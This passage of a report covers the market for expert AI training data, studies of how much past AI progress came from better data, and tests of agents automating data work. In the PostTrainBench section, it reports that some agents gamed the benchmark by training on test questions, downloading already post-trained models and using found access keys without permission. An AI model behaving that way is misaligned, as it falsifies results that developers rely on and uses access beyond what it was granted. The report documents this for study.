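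Some requests are very specialised. Palazzolo reports in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* that OpenAI asked scores of biology PhDs to summarise the laboratory methods for testing how many genetic variants affect gene expression. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) collects reports that OpenAI has also hired former investment bankers and worked with music students from the Juilliard School. Kourabi and Patel write that the experts OpenAI used for GDPval, a test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, averaged 14 years of experience. Job adverts also seek private investigators, rental-counter clerks and experts in early-teen humour. This range suggests that developers are trying to fill gaps in coverage, not just buying more of the data they already have.

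A weak job market helps vendors find these people. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, now also connects job seekers with data work. In August 2025 it reported that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. If office hiring recovers, the same expertise could become more expensive.

### What the work pays

In January 2026, Mercor advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and its website gave an average of $86, according to Fortune (2026). Poets can also earn $150 an hour, a rate Foody discusses in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. The highest reported rate, $1,000 an hour, comes from the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

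Pay is a rough guide to which skills are scarce. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then offered them the same job at $16, and thousands joined, including people in California, where the new rate was below the minimum wage. Developers face no shortage of people for that kind of work. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed, many of them experienced professionals, said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on.

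Demand for expertise in a particular subject can also disappear. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work writing rubrics for a year, until models became so hard to beat that he was lucky to submit one rubric a week. After the project ended, he looked for another but found only requests for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. He had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza.

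Most contractors do this work part-time. Fortune reports that Mercor paid out about $2 million a day, which covers about 23,000 hours at $86 an hour. About 30,000 people work on the platform each week, so they average between five and six hours a week. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that by August the company was paying more than $4 million a day to the same number of contractors. At the January rate of $86 an hour, that would cover about 11 hours a week each. Some earn much more, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

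### How unstable projects affect the data

Projects stop and start largely because of how developers buy data. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to hire chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and the work pauses while the developer tests how the data affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, which takes longer than the vendor budgeted for, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time allowed.

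The pause keeps the developer from buying more data that doesn't work. But some of the chemists may have left by the time the project resumes, and their replacements have to learn what makes a good task. This turnover probably makes quality control harder.

Shorter deadlines can damage the data directly, because workers may use chatbots for part of the work that developers are paying human experts to do. A retail expert had to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would fail to fulfil. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. If the new prompt seemed AI-written, she had another chatbot make it sound more human.

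Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, records what contractors do on their computers and can mark time as unproductive, which may reduce their pay. Vendors say they need such software to record hours accurately and stop contractors from using AI, though it didn't stop the retail expert from doing so. A television producer sometimes switched it off and finished tasks unpaid because he was afraid of losing his place for working too slowly. Unrecorded hours like his make tasks look quicker to produce than they are, so a vendor that relies on the recorded times may set the next deadline too short.

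Secrecy also means that contractors usually don't know which developer they are working for or what the data is meant to improve, so they have to guess what would be useful. And they can't describe the work in detail to another employer, which makes it hard to use their experience to get better pay.

A contractor for another leading developer gave Bianet a similar account. The client sharply cut the time for each task, she lost pay for tasks that ran over, and the number of workers tripled. She had been billing 20 hours a week but billed three hours in total over her last two weeks. The accounts agree on many points, though people who are unhappy with their work may be more willing to talk to reporters. Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. No public study seems to have compared data from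 rushed contractors with data from a stable team, so the size of the effect on models is unknown.

Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, cites research in which 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills and 22% had experienced homelessness. These figures cover data workers in general, so they may not describe the lawyers and bankers Mercor advertises for.

Lawsuits could raise the price of paid data work. Contractors don't get overtime, paid leave or health insurance, and plaintiffs in several class actions argue that vendors control them so closely that they are really employees. In April 2026, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification and unpaid waiting time. Surge and Mercor face similar suits.

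### Recordings, screenshots and old employers' files

Monitoring also creates a store of sensitive material. In April 2026 Mercor faced several federal class actions after a security breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to Bianet. The screenshots may also have shown customers' tasks, which developers try to keep secret.

Paid data work also poses risks for contractors' former employers. A bank is unlikely to sell its internal records to an AI developer, but the developer can pay a former banker to describe how the work is done. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* covers this practice, which is one way to get the undocumented knowledge whose absence causes many coverage gaps. Some contractors have reportedly been asked for actual files from past jobs. These would probably be more realistic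 than documents invented by a role-playing team, but they may belong to the former employer. Foody has acknowledged that contractors' submissions could compromise trade secrets, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

### Mercor's revenue and the contractors' share

Mercor's $614 million is gross revenue, so it includes the money Mercor passed on to contractors. It was 70% more than the total for all of 2025, which was therefore about $360 million.

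More recent figures are annualised, meaning that they scale a short period's sales up to a full year. Foody said in November 2026 that Mercor had sold $250 million in its latest month, or $3 billion annualised, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Actual sales over a year could be lower because customers can pause projects at short notice.

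The documents don't give the contractors' share, but the daily payments above and the annualised revenue in Sacra's company profile *Mercor* allow a rough estimate.

| Date of revenue figure | Annualised gross revenue | Revenue per day | Reported daily payments to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $760 million | $2.1 million | about $2 million (January) |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | $5.5 million | over $4 million (August) |
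| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | $8.2 million | – |

August's revenue was probably between the June and October rates, so the $4 million would be roughly half to three quarters of it. The January figures would leave Mercor almost nothing, which is hard to believe. If "daily" means only working days, payments would be about two thirds of revenue in January and between a third and a half in August. Mercor has to cover its other costs from the rest, and it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries.

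Investors evidently expect the growth to continue. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million in November, at twice its October 2025 valuation. Scale was valued at about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and Forbes values Surge at about $24 billion. These valuations reflect expectations of future profits, so sales are better evidence of how much developers value the data.

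### Data budgets beside compute budgets

Developers' own data budgets are less well documented. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments that year and $8 billion in 2030, and that Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion on environments. Actual spending may be quite different from these plans.

Compute costs OpenAI far more than data. The company expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Its $1 billion data budget for 2025 was equal to about 11% of that year's training budget. In 2026, The Decoder reported a newer forecast that put OpenAI's training costs at nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. If that is a running total, and data spending rises by the same percentage each year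 from $1 billion to $8 billion, it would total about $22 billion over six years, equal to 5% of the training total.

Some forecasts have predicted that data spending will rise, and others that it will fall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast that data will cost $500 million in one year and less in later years. It is unclear when the underlying documents were written, but they may predate the high demand for expert tasks that RL created.

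Mercor's sales suggest spending has grown since the 2025 reports. Model developers paid Mercor about $560 million in six months, more than half of what OpenAI reportedly planned to spend on data from all its suppliers in a year. However, that total comes from several developers, and some of it was for evaluations, which test models instead of training them.

### Whether heavy spending makes data essential

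Repeat purchases of human data are better evidence of its value than first orders. The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo describes contracts worth between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars, some of which individual teams or researchers arrange. A contract of that size may be just an experiment, but developers often measure the effect of one batch before ordering another, so sales that keep growing suggest that many of the experiments worked.

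Such purchases show that developers expect more data to be worth its price, and not how much progress they would lose without it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer's progress depends on compute *C* and expert data *D* according to

*progress = C⁰·⁹ × D⁰·¹*

A developer that wanted the most progress for its money would spend 90% of its budget on compute and 10% on data. Halving the data would reduce progress by only 7%, and cutting it by nine tenths would reduce progress by 21%, though progress would fall to zero without any data. If instead every unit of progress required exactly $9 of compute and $1 of data, the developer would split its budget the same way, but halving the data would halve progress.

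Spending can be a poor guide to importance because some important data is free. Most of the text in Olmo 3's pre-training mix came from a free public archive, and the model couldn't have learned language without text of some kind. A budget for experts and environments leaves out this data and the compute that developers use to generate synthetic data.

Developers might also buy expert data mainly to keep up with each other, as the high price of exclusive tasks suggests. They can replace individual suppliers fairly easily. Many stopped working with Scale after Meta invested in it and hired its chief executive, and Mercor benefited. Palazzolo doubts that any of these start-ups has a lasting advantage. However, the developers that left Scale kept buying expert data, so their departure doesn't show whether they could do without it.

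Demand from companies behind the frontier would be more informative, because they can copy stronger models through distillation instead of buying expert data. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If those developers buy a lot of expert data, distillation is probably not a full substitute for it.

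In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Mercor's sales so far fit this claim, but they would also rise if developers bought data for each profession once and then moved on to the next. In that case, sales could grow for years and then fall once developers had covered every profession.

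## Measurements of how much past progress came from data

Researchers measure how much better data has contributed to AI progress by comparing models from different years and estimating how much computing power the data saved. In the most direct experiment, published in September 2026, better public datasets saved more computing power than better model designs and training methods did. But the experiment used tiny models and easy tests. The two savings also overlapped, so data's share of the total could be anywhere from about half to nine tenths.

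### Why better data counts as algorithmic progress

A compute efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the computation needed for the same capability:

*compute efficiency gain = compute needed the old way ÷ compute needed the new way*

If an old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach 50% on a test and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the new method is five times as efficient. A developer can use less compute to get the same result, or use the original amount to get a model that would have needed five times as much compute with the old method.

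This definition doesn't specify where the gain came from. Most studies start with a list of models and their training compute, release dates and scores, then estimate how much of the improvement came from using more compute and call the rest "algorithmic progress". That remainder includes gains from better-filtered web crawls as well as from better network designs.

Distillation can inflate the remainder further. A review by Anson Ho for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

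### Estimates of the total gain

Ho's review compares four statistical estimates of the yearly gain, all mainly about pre-training. Two came from Ho's own groups, one from Scher, and one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (main method) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
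| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute, and because models soon get nearly full marks on most benchmarks, so few scores can be compared over many years. One method is to pick a level of capability and track how much compute models needed to reach it over time. With so few models, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

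The other method fits a formula relating compute, time and performance. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Whitfill argues that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. None of the estimates fully captures post-training, and training aimed at the benchmarks could make progress look faster than it is.

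Ho's own best guess is that efficiency, including post-training, improves about 10× a year (80% range: 2× to 50×). At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He doubts that changes in algorithms alone could explain a gain that large, since the two models are fairly similar in design. He suggests that better data explains much of it, and that some innovations improve efficiency more in larger training runs.

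### The argument that most of the gain is data

According to Epoch AI's review, the best argument that data matters comes from the researcher Beren Millidge. In 2025 he pointed out that Qwen3, a Chinese open model, is built and trained in almost the same way as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed nearly all the difference to Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and includes a lot of synthetic maths, code and question-answering that resembles benchmark tests. He also noted that the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI were each earning roughly $1 billion a year.

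Millidge based this on experience in the field rather than measurements. His argument also applies better to benchmark scores than to prediction error on ordinary text, the measure behind Ho's 2024 estimate. A model trained on thousands of exam-style problems may do much better on exams but hardly any better at predicting a news article. Ho adds that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

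Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, reached a similar conclusion from how quickly weaker developers catch up. *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that these developers can copy data by querying a rival's model but can't copy its training methods that way, so they should be further behind if methods were the main source of progress. However, a model's answers reflect its training methods and compute as well as its data, so a developer that trains on those answers benefits from all three.

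As a better test, Millidge proposed training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data, using the same compute. He expected the data to account for most of the difference.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) report an experiment of this kind. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and differ in features such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and how the model keeps track of word order. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb.

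They trained models at several compute budgets, up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because comparing prediction error would have been unfair when each model had learned from different text. They repeated runs to reduce the effect of chance.

At the largest budget, six years of improvements raised compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. The yearly factors are about 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes. Patel and Han report that the gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7.

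They also conclude that the two gains are mostly independent. For models trained with about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, they fitted a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each dataset and each recipe, and it explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Their estimate of the joint gain doesn't support that conclusion. If the data and recipe gains were independent in terms of compute, they would multiply, and a developer that adopted both the 2025 data and the 2025 recipe would gain a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But the estimated gain from improving both together is a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years.

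An additive formula can fit well even when the gains overlap this much. For example, four models might have gains of 1 with the old data and recipe, 3.7 with only the new recipe, 12 with only the new data, and 15 with both. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an additive formula would explain 94% of the variation in these models' scores, even though the combined gain is only a third of what independence predicts. So 88% is weak evidence of independence. Noise in the benchmark scores behind all three rates may account for part of the gap between 15 and 44.

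When gains overlap, the credit each factor gets depends on which one is counted first. The table gives shares on a logarithmic scale, so two successive doublings each count for half of a fourfold gain.

| Order of improvements | Gain from data | Gain from recipes | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first, then recipes | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipes first, then data | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |

Data accounts for more of the progress in either order, but only slightly more in the second. Averaging the two results attributes about 72% of the progress to data. Neither order is more correct, because developers improved both factors at the same time.

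### How far the result extends

The largest training run in the experiment used about a fifty-millionth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. That is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for larger models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. The filtering experiments described earlier also suggest that larger models benefit less.

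In another respect, small models make data look less important than it is. OpenWebText has enough text for a 5.8-billion-token run without repetition, so the experiment mostly compares dataset quality. Training Llama 3 on OpenWebText alone would have taken about 1,700 passes, far beyond the point where repetition stops helping. At that size, a developer needs the newer datasets simply because they are larger.

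The gain from better recipes may also be larger than 3.7 in large runs. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design has aimed to make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or using less memory. A change that prevents a run across thousands of chips from failing might save nothing in a run that needs only a few.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of tests, and a different set might make it larger or smaller. Ultra-FineWeb's filter favours text that helps with school-style questions like those in OLMES, so some of the 12-fold gain may come from a closer match between the data and the tests. But *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, a check made while developing an earlier Allen Institute model, found the OLMES tests much less sensitive to a change of data than the DCLM team's tests. Results on English multiple-choice questions are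 also little evidence of performance in other languages or on long tasks.

The experiment also covered a narrow range of data. Most of the recent public datasets are different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. It didn't include the expert demonstrations, synthetic text and RL environments on which developers now spend heavily. The experiment is good evidence that better selection of web text greatly helped small models, but it can't be used to estimate the value of work like Mercor's.

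### Gains that grow with compute

The main rival explanation is that a few changes in method become more valuable as training runs grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho's 2024 estimate. They began with individual improvements in a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The largest gain came from changing where and how the network rescales its internal values, which made training 1.87 times as efficient. A better optimizer made it 1.67 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient.

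These gains overlapped too. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, gives a combined 21.7-fold gain, but the team measured only 7.9-fold. They suggest that the parts of a model are designed to work together, so one old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original setting.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was different because its benefit grew with compute. The team trained models with up to 29 million parameters and fitted the formula

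*L = E + A/Cᵃ*

where *L* is the prediction error, *E* the part that no model can remove, *C* the training compute, and *A* and *a* constants. The exponent *a* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to *C* raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*⁰·³⁹, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

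Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10²² operations, their figure for 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Training on more text per parameter, in line with the Chinchilla results, gives another 3.7-fold gain, and all the other changes together give 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

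On this account, much of the measured progress came from using more compute with the same few ideas. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In his example, a design change that saves a tenth of the compute at one scale makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger, even though nobody has improved the change itself.

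The 3,360 total is much less certain than the measurements behind it. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the team extrapolated their results to about 100,000 times as many. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a total as low as 485 or as high as nearly 36,000, even if the curves still match the measurements at small scale. The paper's first version gave a total of 6,930. The ranking is more robust, since the two changes explained most of the gain in all of these tests.

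Every model in the experiments was trained on the same dataset, C4, so that result doesn't rank data below algorithms. The team also left data out of the total because existing estimates of its effect were too uncertain. The 88% is therefore a share of the gains from methods alone. A factor of about 6.5 in the 22,000 remains unexplained, and better data is one of several possible reasons. Fogelson has said in an online discussion that the team doesn't claim that data must account for that factor, or that its findings explain improvements in capability more broadly.

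The paper cites evidence from larger training runs in the DCLM experiments, which used 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. Most older web datasets in those experiments were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the DCLM team claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured is therefore consistent with these results, though the DCLM models were still far smaller than commercial ones.

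### When data and methods can't be separated

One of the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues credit as algorithmic is partly about data. It replaced an older rule for dividing compute between model size and training data with a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At their 2023 budget, a developer following the new rule needs about 210 billion tokens of text, nearly five times the roughly 43 billion needed under the older one.

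Training methods can also replace data, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues with stronger weight decay and ensembles. Researchers measuring progress could count this as a gain in algorithms, but the methods help by making up for a shortage of data, so a developer with plenty of text would benefit less from them.

Comparisons of existing models rarely show whether better data or better methods made the difference. In a comment on Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute to match two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag. The reader took this as evidence that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody has trained a model with Gopher's methods on the other models' data, so either explanation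 could be right.

A larger comparison of models has the same weakness, since developers who choose their data carefully probably choose their training methods carefully too. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, 2025) predicted the benchmark scores of open models from their size and number of training tokens. Adding other design choices, including what the data contained, improved the predictions by 3% to 28%. Models whose data was 15% to 25% code struck the best balance between language and programming tasks.

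Byrnes also tried to break down one well-documented saving by cause. Training nanochat, a small open model, to the level of GPT-2 costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He attributed the 600-fold difference to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), more efficient use of the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). His factors for algorithms and data resemble the 3.7 and 12.0 from the experiment, but they add little independent support because they are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, and Byrnes says he isn't an expert.

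All of this evidence concerns pre-training, which may explain only a small part of recent progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the errors of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although the models were released almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from post-training and reasoning. Part of the pattern could be an artefact, because the sample was small and the models divided text into tokens in different ways.

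Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pre-training error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The recipe-and-dataset experiment ends before this acceleration. OpenAI's numbers can't show whether the cause was more compute, better methods or better data, because all three can reduce the error on a fixed sample.

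For post-training, it isn't clear that the credit can be divided between data and methods. RL tasks for coding were of little use until developers had a method that could learn from them, and the method achieves nothing without tasks. If neither gives any gain alone but together they give a tenfold gain, whichever came second gets all the credit. Recipes and web data depended on each other less, since each clearly helped without the other.

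## Tests of AI systems doing the data work themselves

AI agents can already do much of the routine work of preparing training data. They write filters, test them by training small models, and turn public software into thousands of practice tasks. But in almost every public test, people had supplied a good pool of material and a reliable way to check the results. The evidence is strongest for programming, where running the code checks the results, and much weaker for office work.

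### Choosing data by trial and error

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has said that many past improvements in pre-training datasets look like ones automated researchers could find by experiment. An agent could write a new filter, train one small model on the filtered text and another on the original, compare their scores, and revise the filter. It wouldn't need a theory of why some pages improve a model more than others. If he is right, progress could speed up once AI systems do the research, even if data drove most past progress.

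Agents would still need compute to run the comparisons. The quick test used for Ultra-FineWeb took about 110 chip-hours, so testing a thousand ideas this way would take about 110,000. The method also works only if results from small models hold for large ones.

*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea directly. Agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs that selected 14.4 million documents, 2.6% of the total, from a 400-billion-token web dataset. To score each program, the system trained a 125-million-parameter model four times on a sample of the selected documents, which took about ten minutes on four chips. The agent saw the result and wrote another program. Each search had 200 of these steps, which would take about 33 hours if they ran one after another.

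The program that did best on prediction error fills a third of its quota at random, which keeps a broad range of subjects. It scores the other pages on features such as length, variety of wording, and how easily a small model can predict the text. Predictable text raises a page's score mainly when the wording is also varied, because boilerplate is predictable too. The program then compares pages three at a time, adding some random noise to their scores, and keeps the one that scores highest.

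This filter barely beat choosing pages at random, though it is a sensible one. For models with up to 897 million parameters, the better of the agents' two final programs lowered prediction error by no more than 0.2%. Based on interpolation between the model sizes tested, that gain is equivalent to roughly 3% of the training compute. At 1.3 billion parameters, both programs did slightly worse than random selection. Their scores on 22 benchmark tasks were mostly higher, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

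Random selection was hard to beat because researchers at Nvidia had already curated the dataset, ClimbMix. The text used to measure prediction error also came from ClimbMix, so programs that left the mixture largely unchanged had an advantage. The DCLM classifier was designed for much rawer web text and raised the error by 5% to 6%, so beating human-designed filters was easier here than it sounds.

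Starting with a better dataset had a much larger effect. Meng and colleagues note that switching from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix cut the time needed to train nanochat to GPT-2's level by 27%. Andrej Karpathy, nanochat's creator, reported in March 2026 that agents had cut the training time by about 11% in two days by changing other parts of the recipe. Greenblatt's argument is about large improvements like the switch to ClimbMix, whereas AutoData tested whether agents could refine a dataset that people had already improved.

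### Good at running experiments, poor at choosing them

Agents had more room for improvement in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agents chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. In each session, an agent made ten attempts, and after each attempt it saw the trained model's scores on eight benchmarks.

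| How the examples were chosen | Average score | Share of the gain from all 665,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average of ten runs | 31.9 | 37% |
| At random, best of ten runs | 32.5 | 45% |
| ICONS, a published method | 33.3 | 54% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |
| Claude Code, required to adapt published methods | 34.0 | 63% |

Each agent's score is the average of its best results from three sessions. The agents searched using the same benchmarks that determined their final scores, so some of the gain is luck. Keeping the best of ten random selections adds 0.6 points, which is more than Claude Code's lead over ICONS. Claude Code had a clearer lead when it chose captioned images for pre-training a small image model, scoring 0.166 compared with 0.147 for the best earlier filter.

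The agents ran the experiments reliably, with fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 attempts, but their ideas were narrow. In one session, Claude Code balanced the examples across several sources and then spent most of its remaining attempts adjusting how many came from each. Only 27% of its attempts across the sessions tried a new kind of method. Giving it summaries of research papers or a list of strategies changed its plans more than it changed its code.

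Kang and colleagues then required Claude Code to adapt a published method in every attempt. The share that tried a new kind of method rose to 67%, and one session reached 34.9, higher than published methods that used ten times as many examples. The winning program picked examples that were difficult for the model, then removed the most difficult ones as probable mistakes. But results varied widely between sessions, and the average rose by only 0.3 points. Another set of rules, which required evidence for each change, lowered the average to 32.9. The agents evidently had access to better ideas than they used, but people had to design a procedure that made them try those ideas, and it wasn't obvious in advance which procedure would help.

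Average scores also kept rising as the researchers increased the number of attempts from ten to 50. An agent that could use another model to rewrite examples, as well as select them, reached a best score of 34.7 after 20 attempts. A developer with a fixed dataset can therefore use compute to find better ways to train on it, although these scores are still well below the 37.1 from training on all the data.

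### Agents in charge of post-training

*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents much more freedom. Each agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on one H100 chip. It has to find or make its own training data and choose how to use it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for the official post-trained version. The agent had to prepare its model for only that test, while the official model also has to handle ordinary users' requests.

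Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that others had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate synthetic data without permission. Their scores rose, but anyone who read the logs would have rejected the work. The cheating came from the agent preparing the data rather than the model being trained, and a developer who looked only at the final score would have trained on the result. Kang's team guarded against test questions in the training data with a program that compared each dataset with the benchmark before training. The program checks for exact matches and long overlaps, so it might miss a reworded question.

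Newer systems give agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that improved results on PostTrainBench. One, DataMaster, records different ways of preparing data as branches of a tree and saves what it learns for later attempts. Another, ANDES, uses reports on a model's weaknesses to decide what synthetic data to generate next. *TrainExplorer* (2026) starts from a library of earlier experience and has one agent propose a change to the data or training and another carry it out.

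RSI-Dojo produces large numbers of post-training tasks. Developers can record agents doing these tasks and train a model on the records to teach it data work. Producing the records takes a lot of compute, though, because each attempt includes training a model. At PostTrainBench's limit of 10 chip-hours per attempt, 64 attempts at one task would take 640 chip-hours.

*Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports that an agent tuning small models used performance feedback to find sound practices, without being told which ones to use. It learned to leave out poor examples and to vary the length of training between tasks. These practices are well established and were very probably described in the training data of the language model behind the agent, so this is better evidence that agents can apply known methods than that they can discover new ones.

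### Turning existing software into tasks

The cheapest way to produce coding tasks is to break software that already works. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used this method to make 50,137 tasks from 128 public repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

An agent first installs a repository's software and runs its tests, and a person spends about seven minutes checking the installation steps. Models and simple programs then add bugs. For example, if a library's software charges a fee only when a book is overdue, deleting that condition would make it charge every borrower. The system reruns the existing tests and keeps a bug only if it makes at least one previously passing test fail. About half the candidate bugs do. Finally, a model writes a bug report like one a user might send.

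The $1,360 includes reports for only about 10,000 of the bugs. Reports for all of them, at 2.5 cents each, would bring the total to about $2,400, or five cents a task. Barber and Denain's interviewees usually quoted at least $200 a task. The products are very different, since the typical SWE-smith bug changes five lines, but the comparison shows how cheap a task becomes when the software and its tests already exist.

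The tasks were useful for training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 8,686 of them, and Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 of its successful trajectories. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. Claude scored 58.2% with the same tools. This was a strong result for an open model in early 2025, but it involved distillation from Claude as well as automatic task creation.

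In smaller experiments, models trained on tasks with model-written bug reports solved 7.7% of the test problems, compared with 7.8% for reports by real users. Bugs that a model introduced on request were less useful than those that arose when it tried to rewrite a function correctly. Training on too many trajectories for easy tasks made the model worse, so the team kept at most three for each task.

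Newer projects start from real code changes. *SWE-Next* (2026) examined 102,582 changes from 3,971 repositories and kept those that made more tests pass without breaking any. That left 2,308 tasks, about one for every 44 changes. It reused each software environment for many changes made around the same time, so the whole process took only 30 hours. Most code changes are evidently unsuitable for this method, because developers often change code without adding a test that would detect the change.

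*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) addresses that problem by having agents write the missing tests. A judging model filters six million code changes down to one million, and agents build the environments and write the tests and instructions. This removes the need for a developer's test, but a model now writes both the task and the test that grades it. If the model gets the purpose of the change wrong, the instructions and the test may contain the same mistake, and running the code won't reveal it.

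### Inventing problems from nothing

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own problems, so it needs no code repositories. Each problem has a short program, an input and the output, such as a program that doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 and the output 7. The model practises predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs the programs to check the answers, so the checks don't depend on the model's judgment.

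The same model earns a reward for solving problems and another for inventing useful ones:

*reward for inventing a problem = 1 − average success rate*

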